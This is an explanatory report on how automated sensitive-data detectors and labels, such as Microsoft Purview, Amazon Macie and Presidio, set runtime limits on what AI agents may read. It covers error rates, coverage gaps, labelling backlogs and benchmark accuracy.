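# How accurately automated tools find sensitive data, and what this means for limits on AI agents

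## How detectors and labels set limits on AI agents

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as file search, email or a database, that it can use during a task. An organisation that deploys an agent has to decide which data the agent may read and which it may send elsewhere, and one way to decide is by how sensitive the data is. For example, a consulting firm might ask an agent to draft a report for a client, and let it read internal files but not confidential ones. That rule is easy to apply to files that carry a sensitivity label, a tag such as Public or Confidential that other software can act on, but most of the files in the project folder have no label.

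The firm could give the agent access to all the unlabelled files, which would expose any confidential material in them. It could block access to all of them, which would leave the agent with little to write from. Or it could run a detector, which is any software that decides whether content is sensitive, and block only the files it flags. Detectors make mistakes, so the agent would be able to read sensitive files that the detector missed and would be blocked from harmless files that it flagged.

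### The operating envelope

The firm's rule is part of the agent's operating envelope, the stated conditions under which the agent may act. The idea comes from automated driving, where engineers call it the operational design domain. SAE International, which publishes the standard vocabulary for driving automation, defines this domain as the operating conditions under which a driving system is "specifically designed to function". BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), a glossary entry from the British standards body, repeats the definition and gives examples of these conditions, such as weather, geography, time of day and road type.

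European law uses nearly the same definition and attaches a duty to it. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), a fully automated vehicle must recognise the boundaries of its domain, detect when a condition no longer holds, and respond. At the boundary it must stop safely and warn the operator, if it has one. The conditions it must recognise include rain, fog, light intensity, lane markings and road category, each of which it can get from a sensor or a map.

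Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, extended the idea to AI in general. She argued that nobody can assess the risk of a general-purpose model without first stating where it will operate, because it has too many possible uses. More recent work applies the idea to agents. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) formally defines an agent's envelope, which includes the actions it may take, the subject areas it may reason about and the regulations that bind its decisions. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, add access restrictions and privacy constraints to the physical conditions that driving engineers use.

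A condition in the envelope limits an agent only if some component can test it while the agent is working, before the agent reads, uses or sends something. This test, called a runtime check, needs a way to observe the condition and a known error rate. Engineers interviewed for *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (2023) likewise said that detecting a driving system's design domain required both a statement of what to detect and a figure for detection accuracy. Bensalem and colleagues argue that an agent's check returns yes or no for each input, but any guarantee over many inputs has to be a probability. "This agent does not read confidential files" is therefore shorthand for a claim about the share of confidential files that the check stops.

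Many of the limits on today's agents concern things that software can observe exactly. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) surveyed current products and found limits on tools and commands, files and directories, networks, execution environments, code repositories and cloud resources, and credentials. Software can check whether a file is in an allowed directory, but it has to infer whether the file is sensitive, because that depends on what the file means and to whom. Even a detector that works as designed can miss what the limit is meant to protect. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) notes that the boundary engineers set for a whole system does not always match any boundary in the data a model receives. In the consulting firm, a detector might find every card number and still let through an unsigned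 merger plan that contains none.

The default determines what happens to a file when nothing is known about it. *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (2024) describes a "permissive assumption", under which a vehicle may drive on all types of road if its specification does not mention road types. Similarly, a rule that blocks only files labelled Confidential allows access to all unlabelled files.

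### One file, from scan to refusal

Suppose the project folder contains an unlabelled Word document of onboarding notes, with the client's payment card details on the second page. Microsoft's data-protection suite, Purview, provides a concrete example of what happens to such a file.

1. **Scan.** A service opens the stored file and extracts its text. Microsoft supports Word, PowerPoint, Excel and PDF files for automatic labelling in its SharePoint and OneDrive storage, and the service skips a file that someone has open. The share of data, formats or kinds of content that a detector can examine at all is its coverage.
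2. **Detection.** The service runs one or more detectors over the text. For each kind of sensitive data they return a count of matches and a confidence level.
3. **Label.** An administrator has written a condition, such as "at least one card number at high confidence", and tied it to the label Confidential. The notes meet the condition, so the service attaches the label. When a file meets the conditions for several labels, the most sensitive one wins.
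4. **Policy.** The agent requests the file. A runtime check compares the label with the firm's rule for this agent.
5. **Action.** The check refuses the request, and the agent has to carry on without the notes or ask a person for help.

The check at step 4 examines the label and not the content, so if the detector misses the card details, the check treats the unlabelled notes like any harmless file. By default, automatic labelling does not replace a label that a person applied by hand, even one of lower sensitivity, although Microsoft lets administrators change this. If an employee had once marked the notes Public, they would stay Public even if the detector correctly found the card details. When an email attachment matches, the service labels the message but not the attachment.

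Some systems run the detector when the agent reads or sends something, so they don't need stored labels. This avoids outdated labels, but the decision still depends on the detector.

### The strictest-label rule

Refusing access is enough only for agents that never need sensitive data. Many useful agents do need it, so there must also be limits on where the data may go next. Information-flow control is a security method that labels data and carries those labels over to anything a program derives from it. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) traces the method to work by Denning in 1976.

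The method needs an ordering of labels and an operation, the join (written ⊔), that returns the least strict label at least as strict as both of its inputs. With two labels, L for public and H for secret, L ⊔ H = H. An agent's working context, which is all the text the model has in front of it, takes the join of everything the agent has read:

context label = label₁ ⊔ label₂ ⊔ … ⊔ labelₙ

The context takes the strictest label of anything the agent has read. If the agent opens a Public brief and an Internal schedule, its context is Internal. If it then opens a Confidential contract, its context becomes Confidential, and so does the draft report, even if no sentence in the draft comes from the contract. Labels can also be lists of authorised readers, and the join then keeps only the people who appear on every list.

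Costa, Köpf and colleagues built an agent on this principle at Microsoft (*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, 2025). Before each consequential tool call, a policy engine checks the labels and allows or blocks the call according to fixed rules. For example, it could block an email to an outside address once the context is labeled Confidential.

The rule is blunt because a language model mixes everything in its input, and no dependable method shows which parts shaped a given output. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) concludes that for now one can only assume the output carries the labels of all the inputs. As a result, the context label can soon become too restrictive for the agent to do its work. Costa and colleagues reduce this problem by storing some results in variables, which the model can pass from tool to tool without reading, and by letting a separate, isolated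 model extract narrow answers from them.

These limits depend on correct labels. Even if the policy engine applies every rule correctly, it can still let card details out if the file that held them had no label. A false alarm early in a task raises the context label for everything that follows, and a false alarm becomes more likely as the agent reads more files.

### How each family of detector reaches a decision

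**Pattern rules** look for text in a given format. Microsoft calls these rules sensitive information types. According to Microsoft's *Learn about sensitive information types*, each pattern has a primary element, such as a nine-digit number, and may require supporting elements, such as the words "Social Security Number", within a set distance of it. A checksum, an arithmetic test that genuine numbers satisfy, can screen out some accidental matches.

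**Exact match** flags content that contains a value from a database of the organisation's own data, such as its customers' account numbers. It doesn't flag a random nine-digit number that belongs to no customer, but it also misses the account number of a customer who joined after the last refresh of the database.

**Document fingerprinting**, as Microsoft describes it, recognises a file as a variation on a template. It suits standard forms, where the blank form is known and only the entries differ. It doesn't suit a memo written from scratch, because there is no template to match.

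**Trainable classifiers** learn from examples to recognise a kind of document, such as a contract or an invoice. An administrator supplies samples that belong to the category and samples that do not, then checks the classifier's predictions by hand until its accuracy stabilises. The classifier assesses the document as a whole, not particular strings inside it. Microsoft's own classifiers work only on unencrypted items, and those built by customers work only in English. To improve a published classifier, a customer has to delete it and start again with more samples.

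**Named-entity models** mark names, addresses and similar expressions in running text. *Strong Multilingual Privacy Tagging at Encoder Speed* (Graehl, 2026) describes one that scores each token (a word or piece of a word) for its type and its position: beginning, inside or end of an expression, a complete expression by itself, or outside any expression. A decoder then picks the highest-scoring valid sequence of labels. In "Maria Lopez called", for example, "Maria" is labeled as the beginning of a person's name, "Lopez" as the end, and "called" as outside. The operator can add a constant to the "outside" score to make the model mark fewer expressions, which reduces false alarms but increases the number of missed items.

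**Language models** receive the task as written instructions. To produce training data, Graehl gave language models definitions of 31 entity types with worked examples and had them copy out each sensitive expression. Ordinary software then located the copied strings in the text, so the models did not have to count characters. A language model can also judge a whole document against a definition in prose, such as "anything that would weaken our position in this negotiation", which no regular expression can capture. But the open-weight language models in Graehl's comparison ran roughly 30 to 1,100 times slower than his named-entity model.

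Working systems often combine several types of detector. *Redacting Personal Data* (Yashwant, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) compares designs built around Presidio, Microsoft's tool for finding personal data (information that identifies or describes a person). Presidio alone took a median of 37.59 milliseconds, while a hybrid that used a named-entity component directly for people's names and patterns for structured identifiers took 13.48 milliseconds. Microsoft's *Use trainable classifiers for complex content* gives the example of a business contract worth more than $100,000, where a classifier recognises the type of document and a pattern finds the sum.

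### A card number in a pattern rule

The onboarding notes contain the line "Paid by Visa, card number 4000 1234 5678 9017, exp 09/28" (the number is invented). Microsoft's *Credit card number* gives the rule that applies to this line.

The detector first looks for 14 to 19 digits in the format of a major card brand. It then applies the Luhn test, which doubles every second digit starting from the right, subtracts 9 from any result above 9, and adds everything up. The total must be a multiple of 10. Here the doubled digits contribute 33 and the others 27, so the total is 60 and the number passes. If the final digit were 0 instead of 7, the total would be 53 and the detector would reject the number. The detector also skips numbers that banks reserve for testing.

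Finally, the detector searches for supporting evidence within 300 characters of the number, either a keyword from a long multilingual list or a date formatted like an expiry date. "Visa" and "card number" are both on the list, so the match is high confidence. Without such evidence nearby, the same number is a low-confidence match.

This method can miss real card numbers and flag other numbers by mistake. In a long spreadsheet, the heading "Card number" may be thousands of characters above the four-hundredth entry. If nothing else in the row counts as evidence, that entry gets only low confidence, and a policy that acts on high confidence does not apply to it. False alarms can occur because one in ten random strings of digits passes the Luhn test, and because the keywords that count as evidence include "transaction number" and "reference number". A 16-digit payment reference labelled "reference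 number" would therefore count as a high-confidence card number if it happened to begin like one and pass the test.

The rules also change over time. Microsoft's *Removing support for relaxed proximity matching in out-of-box sensitive information types* (February 2026) notified customers that the company's built-in types now apply stricter distance rules and that some content that used to match may no longer match. An agent's limits can therefore change even if nobody has edited the file or the policy.

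### What the confidence levels mean

The low, medium and high confidence levels correspond to the numbers 65, 75 and 85. These look like probabilities, and Microsoft once described them that way. Its *What the sensitive information types in SharePoint Server 2016 look for* describes a policy that finds a card number with supporting evidence as "85% confident". The current description of the card rule uses "high confidence" instead.

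A confidence level reflects how much supporting evidence a pattern requires, and the person who writes the rule assigns it. Microsoft's *Create a custom sensitive information type using PowerShell* illustrates this with a rule for employee numbers. Nine digits alone get 65, and nine digits with a date get 75. The 85 pattern also requires a word such as "badge" and the absence of phrases such as "credit card". Microsoft advises rule writers to think of the value as a "unique ID for each pattern". They can assign an 85 without testing the rule on any documents, so the number is not a measured probability and does not imply that 15% of matches are wrong.

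The levels do have an order. According to Microsoft, high confidence brings the fewest false alarms and the most misses, while low confidence, which also returns all medium and high matches, brings the reverse. A rule that blocks an agent only on high-confidence matches is therefore the most lenient of the three, though people setting limits can mistake it for the strictest because of its name.

### Counting errors

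Evaluators measure how often a detector is right by comparing its output with reference labels, which are judgments, usually made by people, about which items are sensitive. In the invented example below, reviewers read 1,000 files and find 100 sensitive ones, and a detector then processes the same files.

| | Detector flags | Detector does not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 80 | 20 | 100 |
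| Not sensitive | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

- **Prevalence** is the share of all items that are truly sensitive: 100 of 1,000, or 10%.
- **Recall** is the share of truly sensitive items that the detector flags: 80 of 100, or 80%.
- **Precision** is the share of flagged items that are truly sensitive: 80 of 125, or 64%.
- **False positive rate** is the share of non-sensitive items that the detector wrongly flags: 45 of 900, or 5%.
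- **F1** combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall): here, 71%.

For the consulting firm, the 20 missed files are possible leaks, and the 45 false alarms are files the agent cannot use. F1 combines precision and recall with equal weight, but a leak and a wrongly blocked file are unlikely to harm the firm equally. Two detectors with the same F1 can differ greatly in how many sensitive files they let through and how many harmless files they block.

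Precision also depends on prevalence, the share of files that are sensitive, and not only on the detector. The audit *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) found sensitive personal data in 15,956 documents, 4.0% of a large set of scanned documents. If prevalence in the invented test were 4% instead of 10%, with recall and false positive rate unchanged, the detector would flag 32 sensitive files and 48 harmless ones, and its precision would fall from 64% to 40%. Prevalence varies with the type of document and the definition of sensitive. In an earlier sample of résumés from the same collection, 7.7% contained a Social Security number and 43.6% contained a date of birth.

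### Spans, columns and documents

These measures all count items, but depending on the study, an item can be a span (a stretch of text such as one name), a column in a table, or a whole document.

The criteria for a correct match differ even when detectors are scored on spans. Graehl's main score accepts a match if the overlap covers at least 80% of both the detected span and the reference span, whatever type of data the detector names. A stricter score counts only identical boundaries, and the strictest also requires the correct type. Another variant counts single characters. On one set of texts, the choice of score alone lowered his final model's result from 80.2 for exact boundaries to 76.3 when the type also had to be right.

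A detector's accuracy on single spans can differ greatly from its accuracy on whole documents. The test collection in *REDACT* (Vats, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) has 324,078 marked items in 13,427 records, or about 24 per record. If a detector finds each item with a probability of 95% and its misses are independent, it will almost never fail to label such a record as sensitive, because one hit out of 24 is enough. To remove all the personal data, it must find every item, which it does only about 29% of the time (0.95²⁴). Neither result would hold exactly in practice, because a detector that misses a format once will probably miss it again, so real misses tend to cluster. The detector would still be very good at labelling records but poor at redacting them.

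False alarms accumulate in a similar way. If a detector wrongly marks one word in 10,000, a 2,000-word document with no sensitive data has about an 18% chance of at least one false alarm, again assuming independence. A policy that blocks access after a single match would then keep the agent out of nearly a fifth of such documents.

Measured recall also depends on whether a test counts columns or spans. A column of 10,000 card numbers is one item in a column-level test and 10,000 items in a span-level test. A detector that finds this column but misses nine small ones has a recall of 10% by column, though its recall by span could exceed 99%. Evaluators may also disagree on whether a free-text column is sensitive when only three of its thousands of cells mention a diagnosis.

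The consulting firm's rule applies to files, so the firm needs recall and a false positive rate per file. Span-level tests usually cannot provide a false positive rate even for spans, because calculating it requires counting the non-sensitive spans, and a text has no definite number of them. This is one reason such tests report precision, recall and F1.

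## How much data is labelled or scanned in deployed systems

A rule based on labels works only on correctly labelled files, and many organisations may have labelled few of their sensitive files correctly. Cyera, a company that sells software for finding and labelling sensitive data, has published counts from organisations that use Microsoft 365, the office suite that includes SharePoint and OneDrive. The numbers are alarming, but Cyera's own classifier decided which files were sensitive and which labels were wrong. Product documentation gives firmer evidence, but only about which files automatic labelling cannot reach and how long it takes to label the rest.

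### Counts from working organisations

Cyera's *Announcing the Copilot Risk Report* (2026) describes the company's assessments of "hundreds" of corporate Microsoft 365 environments. Cyera found that 97% of the sensitive data had no sensitivity label and that 83% of existing labels were "wrong or under-labeled". Roughly 40% of file types, including CSV tables, ZIP archives, images and source code, cannot carry a label. In a typical environment, every employee could open more than 23,000 sensitive files, and so could Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot, because it can read whatever its user can.

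If these figures are right, a rule that blocks an agent only from files labelled Confidential would let it read nearly all the sensitive files its user can open. But Cyera gives only the rough size of its sample. It also offers the assessment free to companies considering Copilot, as an introduction to its products, so the sample may over-represent organisations that already suspected a problem with their labels.

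Cyera's publications use the 40% figure in different ways. It refers to file types in the July announcement, but to files in a May article (Cyera, 2026). In Cyera's *How to Find and Fix Mislabeled Sensitive Data Before Enabling Microsoft Copilot* (2026), published in June, it is the share of data that "goes mislabeled". The share of file types that cannot carry a label can differ greatly from the share of files. For example, four of an organisation's ten file types might be unable to carry a label but make up only 5% of its files.

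The two headline figures are also hard to reconcile with a third. If 97% of sensitive data has no label and 83% of the labels on the rest are wrong, only about 0.5% of sensitive data has a correct label (3% × 17%). But Cyera's *Why Data Security Will Make or Break Copilot Success* reports that 3.2% of sensitive files have accurate labels. The 97% may include files with a wrong label as well as those with none. In that case, if 83% of the labels on sensitive files are wrong, about 19% of sensitive files have some label (3.2% ÷ 17%) and about 81% have none. Or the 83% may count labels on all files, including harmless ones. An organisation would need to know which explanation is right, because replacing wrong labels is a different job from adding missing ones, and Microsoft's default settings make wrong labels harder to replace.

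Another vendor, Concentric AI, measured sensitive content rather than labels. According to TechRadar's *Microsoft Copilot has access to three million sensitive data records per organization*, it analysed its own customers' data in 2025 and found privileged information in 57% of the data shared organisation-wide, and in close to 70% in finance and healthcare. These figures are far above the 4.0% of documents with sensitive personal data in the RVL-CDIP audit, but privileged business information is a much broader category and the collections are very different. Concentric AI also found that organisations held an average of nearly seven million records more than ten years old.

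Guidance from Microsoft, which also sells labelling software, broadly supports these findings but gives no figure. *Verify Data Protection Readiness for AI Workloads* refers to a "large volume of legacy content that was never manually labeled" and advises organisations to check their labels before they turn on Copilot or deploy agents.

### Who decided that a label was wrong

Cyera's assessments use the company's own product to decide which labels are correct. Cyera's *Copilot is ready. Your data isn't* says that the company's "AI classification engine" evaluates a customer's environment, and a Cyera expert then walks the customer through the results. The company describes no step in which people read a sample of the files to check the engine. It also sells the same engine as the way to apply correct labels. The 83% is therefore the rate at which existing labels disagree with Cyera's classifier,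 with every disagreement counted as a labelling error.

This circularity affects the two headline figures differently. Suppose the engine flags 100 files as sensitive and 97 of them have no label. Cyera advertises "95%+ precision" in *Secure M365 · Copilot Readiness*, so at most five of the 100 should be false alarms. If all five are unlabelled, 92 of the 95 truly sensitive files have no label, which is still 97%. Even if half the flagged files were false alarms, all of them unlabelled, the figure would fall only to 94%.

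Files the engine missed could change the result more. Employees may be most likely to label documents such as board papers and merger plans, which contain no card numbers and are harder for the engine to recognise. If it missed 50 such files and all were labelled, the unlabelled share would be 97 of 150, or 65%. That is an extreme case, but a precision figure alone cannot rule it out.

The 83% figure is less reliable because it depends on the exact level of sensitivity, not just on whether a label exists, and each organisation defines its own levels. One firm might reserve Confidential for client contracts and deliberately mark its staff phone list Internal, while a classifier with a general model of personal data rates the phone list higher. The figure also combines labels that are too low, which let an agent read sensitive files, with labels that are wrong in other ways, which may only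 block the agent from harmless files.

To measure labelling independently, an organisation would draw files at random, have people judge them against its own policy, and report missing, too-low and too-high labels separately. Until it does this, Cyera's numbers give it reason to suspect that most of its sensitive files are unlabelled, but it can't use them as an estimate in a calculation.

### Files that Microsoft's automatic labelling misses

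Automatic labelling covers Office files only in the current formats (.docx, .xlsx and .pptx), not the older .doc, .xls and .ppt, although SharePoint can display a label that an older file already has when a user uploads it. Labelling covers PDFs only if an administrator has turned on PDF support, and even then digitally signed PDFs cannot carry labels. SharePoint also cannot read or label password-protected documents. At the consulting firm, the files left out could include signed contracts and documents that employees protected with passwords because they thought them sensitive.

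Some files in supported formats contain no text that a tool can read. A scanned PDF contract, for example, may contain only a picture of the words. Microsoft warns that automatic labelling cannot scan such content unless the organisation turns on optical character recognition, which converts pictures of text into text and costs extra.

The service skips open files and usually labels them later, but some files never get a label. Some SharePoint libraries require users to check out a document before they edit it, and Microsoft treats every file in such a library as open. The service also skips attachments to items in SharePoint lists, so if a manager attaches a medical certificate to an entry in a list of staff absences, the certificate stays unlabelled.

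The service labels emails as people send or receive them, and does not scan those already in a mailbox. If the firm turned on its policy last month and lets an agent search five years of email, the service has scanned only the last month of it.

Old files have a similar problem. Microsoft re-evaluates a file when someone creates, opens or edits it. Microsoft's *On-demand classification (preview)* describes a separate scan that an administrator must start to reach files nobody has touched. By default, this scan selects only items from the last year, so the administrator must widen the date range to include older ones. Each scan can handle up to 5 million files in 1,000 locations. Microsoft charges for these scans by use, on top of its E5 enterprise licence.

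New detection rules don't automatically apply to old content either. Suppose the consulting firm writes a custom sensitive information type to detect the code names of its client projects. An automatic labelling policy that uses this type will look for the code names only in files created or edited afterwards. The same is true when the firm changes an existing custom type, so two files with identical text can have different labels if only one was edited after the change. An on-demand scan can apply the current rule to the older file.

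An administrator can also lose a detector without noticing. Microsoft can generate a policy for stored files from the conditions already applied while people edit documents. If those conditions combine sensitive information types with trainable classifiers, the generated policy keeps only the sensitive information types, so a stored contract that only a classifier would recognise stays unlabelled. The firm also could not train its own classifier on its French contracts, because of the English-only limit.

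Organisations can label a larger share of their files without using a detector. Microsoft now lets existing files inherit the default label of their SharePoint library. This label depends on a file's location, not its contents, so a list of card numbers in a library with the default label Internal is labelled Internal. A high share of labelled files is therefore weak evidence that the labels are right.

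### Sampling by Amazon and Google

Amazon Macie and Google's Sensitive Data Protection look for sensitive data in cloud storage, which holds files in containers called buckets. Both can read some formats that Microsoft's service cannot label, but their continuous monitoring mainly describes whole buckets. The table compares Microsoft's automatic labelling with this monitoring, which Amazon and Google call discovery.

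| | Microsoft Purview | Amazon Macie | Google Sensitive Data Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| What gets a label or score | Each file or email | Each bucket | Each bucket, or each table and column |
| PowerPoint files | Yes (.pptx) | Not on the supported list | Yes, under 30 MiB |
| CSV tables | No | Yes | Yes |
| Contents of ZIP archives | No | Yes | Yes |
| Text in images | Only with text recognition, at extra cost | No | Common formats under 4 MiB, in some regions |
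| Audio and video | No | No | No |

Macie's automated discovery samples files instead of reading them all. AWS's *How automated sensitive data discovery works* explains that Macie groups files that probably have similar content, based on details such as their bucket, file extension and date of last change. Each day it analyses a sample from these groups, giving priority to buckets it has not yet examined. It does not reanalyse a file unless the file has changed, which implies that automated discovery would not apply a newly added detection rule to unchanged files it has already analysed.

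Sampling is reasonable for finding which buckets deserve attention, but it is a poor basis for deciding whether an agent may read a particular file. Suppose a bucket contains 10,000 similar-looking files, ten of which are sensitive. A random sample of 100 would miss all ten about 90% of the time. AWS warns that no single sample is guaranteed to be conclusive. Macie gives a new bucket a score of 50 and the label "Not yet analyzed", then lowers the score each time it analyses a file and finds no sensitive data. The bucket can therefore receive the label "Not sensitive" while many of its files remain unread.

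AWS's *Supported storage classes and formats* excludes several kinds of storage, including Glacier Deep Archive, and Macie cannot read encrypted files unless it has access to the key. Customers can also set up discovery jobs for buckets they choose, but a quota may limit how much data these jobs can scan. AWS Fundamentals' *AWS Amazon Macie Service Limits*, a third-party list, gives a default of 5 terabytes per account per month. At that rate, scanning 100 terabytes would take 20 months, though customers can ask for a higher quota.

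Google offers two kinds of scan. Discovery produces a summary for each bucket or table, while inspection records the exact location of each finding within one bucket or table, according to Google Cloud's *Learn about your data through discovery and inspection*. A rule about single files would therefore need inspection. According to Google Cloud's *Supported file types and scanning modes*, discovery skips files with extensions it does not recognise, such as a client list saved as "clients.dat", while inspection converts them to text and scans them, with lower detection quality.

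Customers can limit how many bytes an inspection reads from each file. Google ignores this limit for PDFs, images and current Office formats when it parses them normally, but applies it to CSV tables. If an inspection reads only the top of a long table, it will miss card numbers near the bottom. A limit that is too small can also make the software treat the table as plain text, so it can't use the column headings as evidence.

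Google Cloud's *Overview of sensitive data discovery* is less clear about when a changed rule applies to data that Google has already profiled. It states that, by default, changes to the detection settings affect only future scans and do not trigger a new one, but it later gives a default schedule under which Google rescans a bucket after 30 days if those settings have changed. An organisation that needs new rules to apply to old data should set the schedule explicitly. Google also skips data in regions that the service does not support, and shows an error.

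### How long a backlog takes

Microsoft limits the number of files that its service can label each day in one tenant, which is an organisation's own Microsoft 365 environment. Microsoft had previously raised this ceiling from 25,000 to 100,000, and in autumn 2026 it moved to 500,000. For an organisation with 50 million files to label, the minimum time falls from 500 days to 100:

50,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 500 days

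50,000,000 ÷ 500,000 = 100 days

Microsoft (2026) announced on 27 August that its auto-labelling policies "now process" up to 500,000 files a day. Its notice to administrators, *Auto-labeling scale increase for SharePoint and OneDrive* (2026), gives a later schedule, with a preview in September and worldwide release due to finish by late October. *Two Microsoft pages, two different file limits* (2026), by the Microsoft partner Braintree, points out that Microsoft's documentation still gave the old limit of 100,000 in August. Braintree recommends that administrators check the daily total in the Purview portal, where a figure above 100,000 would confirm that the higher limit applies to their tenant.

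The calculation assumes that all 50 million files meet the conditions for a label. Microsoft's documentation defines the ceiling by the number of files labelled, so if only a tenth of the files qualify, labelling them takes 50 days at the old ceiling and 10 at the new one. New files add to the time. If employees create 50,000 qualifying files a day and these count towards the same ceiling, clearing a backlog of 50 million takes 1,000 days at the old ceiling and about 111 at the new one.

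Other limits add work for administrators. They must run a policy in simulation before they can turn it on. The simulation shows which files the policy would label and can take 12 hours. If the policy matches more files than the simulation limit allows, they cannot turn it on. Microsoft's *Auto-labeling simulation scale increase from 4 million to 20 million items* (2026) announced a higher limit, also due by late October. An organisation with 50 million matching files needs at least 13 policies under the old limit and at least three under the new one. If nobody has opened those files for years, it also needs at least ten on-demand scans.

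Microsoft says the higher limit adds no new labelling conditions, so the service will make the same kinds of mistakes as before on up to five times as many files a day. While it works through the backlog, an agent allowed to read unlabelled files can still read any the service has not reached, which is half the backlog after 50 of the 100 days.

### Which label wins

When a detector finds sensitive content in a file that already has a label, Microsoft's service decides whether to replace it by looking at who or what applied the old label and which label is more sensitive. These are the rules for stored files:

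| Existing label | New label is more sensitive | New label is less sensitive |
|---|---|---|
| Applied by a person | Existing label stays, unless an administrator has allowed overrides | Existing label stays |
| Applied automatically or by default | New label replaces it | Existing label stays |

The override for files dates from April 2026, according to Microsoft's *Override manually applied labels and Remove labels with Auto-labeling* (2026). If Cyera is right that most existing labels are wrong, and people applied many of them by hand, the default setting stops auto-labelling from correcting those errors.

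Correcting a false alarm can also leave a file with too low a label later. Suppose the service mistakes a payment reference for a card number and labels a file Confidential, and an employee correctly changes the label to Internal. Purview now treats the label as manual, and later scans do not change it, as the administrator TRGx (2026) reported on Microsoft's forum in *Rollback Script for Purview Auto Labels Using PnP/Graph*. If a colleague adds real card numbers a month later, the file will still be labelled Internal, even if the detector finds them. TRGx was trying to avoid this with a script that would make such corrections through a software account instead of a user's.

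Even when one policy is allowed to override manual labels, a manual label stays if another active policy applies a label without that permission. The simulation tests one policy at a time, so it does not show this conflict. An administrator can therefore see a Public label corrected in the simulation and later find it unchanged.

Labels that are too high can also persist, because automatic labelling never replaces a label with a less sensitive one. If a detector wrongly marks a harmless file Highly Confidential, a better detector will not lower the label later. A person can change it, or an administrator can use another option introduced in April 2026 to remove a chosen label from files that no longer meet a policy's conditions. Unless another policy labels the file, it is then unlabelled, and an agent blocked only from labelled files can read it.

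## Detector accuracy on benchmark text

A detector that can open a file may still miss the sensitive data in it. Researchers measure this using benchmarks, which are collections of text with reference labels. Real personal records are hard to share, so most of this text comes from language models or templates, with invented names and numbers.

The same detector can score very differently on different benchmarks. *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (De Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026) reports an F1 of 0.96 for Privacy Filter, a free OpenAI model that marks personal data in text. *Surprise Masking* (Tyagi, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026), also from OpenAI, reports an F1 of 0.325 for the same model on another benchmark. Much of this gap probably comes from differences in what each benchmark counts as personal data and how evaluators score a match. The consulting firm therefore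 can't treat either score as the share of its own sensitive files that a detector would find. Both benchmarks test only for personal data, so they don't measure how well a detector finds merger plans or negotiating positions.

### Five detectors on the same records

REDACT, from the business software company ServiceNow, is one of the broadest of these benchmarks. Vats and colleagues varied nine features of a record, including its language, format, length and subject area. Covering every combination would have taken 10,886,400 records, so they planned a much smaller set in which every pair of values, such as Hindi and a log entry, would occur at least once. A language model wrote each record and listed the personal data in it, and ordinary software then located each listed item in the text. The finished benchmark has 13,427 records in 25 languages and covers 51 types of personal data, from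 names and passport numbers to religion and trade union membership.

The team ran five detectors on 1,000 of these records, 40 in each language. Presidio combines pattern matching with a named-entity model. GLiNER is a named-entity model whose input includes the names of the types to look for. The other three were Privacy Filter and two general-purpose language models, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, which received the same instructions.

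| Detector | F1, any overlap | F1, exact boundaries | F1, average over types | Recall, most sensitive tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 0.195 | 0.145 | 0.063 | 0.07 |
| GLiNER | 0.320 | 0.293 | 0.224 | 0.42 |
| Privacy Filter | 0.512 | 0.171 | 0.254 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.597 | 0.558 | 0.565 | 0.74 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.636 | 0.602 | 0.619 | 0.77 |

The first column gives the main score, which counts a detection as correct if it has the right type and overlaps the reference span at all. Privacy Filter's score falls by two-thirds when the boundaries must match exactly, so it often finds the right place but marks more or less text than the reference. This hardly matters to a firm that blocks whole files, but a span that is too short leaves part of the data visible after redaction. The average over types gives rare types as much weight as common ones, and Presidio's is low because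 it fails almost completely on many of them.

The most sensitive tier includes health, religion, criminal offences and dates of birth. Four of the five detectors did best in this tier, but Presidio's recall was only 0.07, compared with 0.23 in the least sensitive tier. Vats and colleagues warn that such facts may be unusually explicit in generated text. A generated staff record might contain "Religion: Catholic", while a real email might contain only a remark that a colleague has hospital appointments every Tuesday. Human annotators also disagreed more about the tiers than about the other labels.

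Privacy Filter's recall of 0.57 in this tier is particularly hard to interpret. The tool has no category for religion, and the paper attributes much of the result to the tool's broad labels for identifiers and accounts. But under the paper's rules, account numbers and government identifiers belong to the middle tier, not this one.

REDACT also distinguishes between complete items, such as a full name, partial items, such as the last four digits of a Social Security number, and masked items, such as "[NAME]". Presidio found 23% of complete items, 2% of partial items and 7% of masked ones. GPT-4.1 found 78% of partial items and Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 84%, though both did worse on masked ones. Missing a mask is less serious for the consulting firm than missing a partial number, because the masked text no longer contains the name, while a partial number can still help someone identify a customer.

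### A missing rule or a missed match

A detector can have low recall because it has no rule for some types of data, or because it has a rule that often fails. The two causes combine as follows:

overall recall = share of sensitive items whose type the detector covers × recall on those items

Suppose one detector covers types that make up 60% of a firm's sensitive items and finds 90% of those, for an overall recall of 54%. Another covers every type and also finds 54% of the items. The firm could improve the first detector by adding rules for the missing types, and until then it would know which types to protect in some other way. New rules would help the second detector much less, because its misses could occur in any type.

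Presidio's results on REDACT probably reflect both causes. A pattern for complete card numbers doesn't match just the last four digits, which would explain some of the drop on partial items. Presidio's near-zero scores on many types suggest that it lacks rules for them, but the scores alone don't prove this.

*PIIBench* (Jha, 2026) merges ten existing datasets into one benchmark. Presidio found none of the 23 credit card items in its test, although Presidio has a rule for card numbers. Some items may not have been card numbers, because the benchmark puts security codes and the names of card issuers in the same category. Invented card numbers may also fail the Luhn test, and a detector that applies the test would correctly reject them. REDACT reduces this problem by requiring its invented numbers to pass.

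Presidio also scored zero on international bank account numbers (IBANs), which Jha says it does not cover. But *OpenAI Privacy Filter* (Uppala, 2026), an independent test of several detectors, lists an IBAN rule among Presidio's built-in rules. A firm can investigate a zero score by giving the detector a few valid examples and checking whether any rule matches them.

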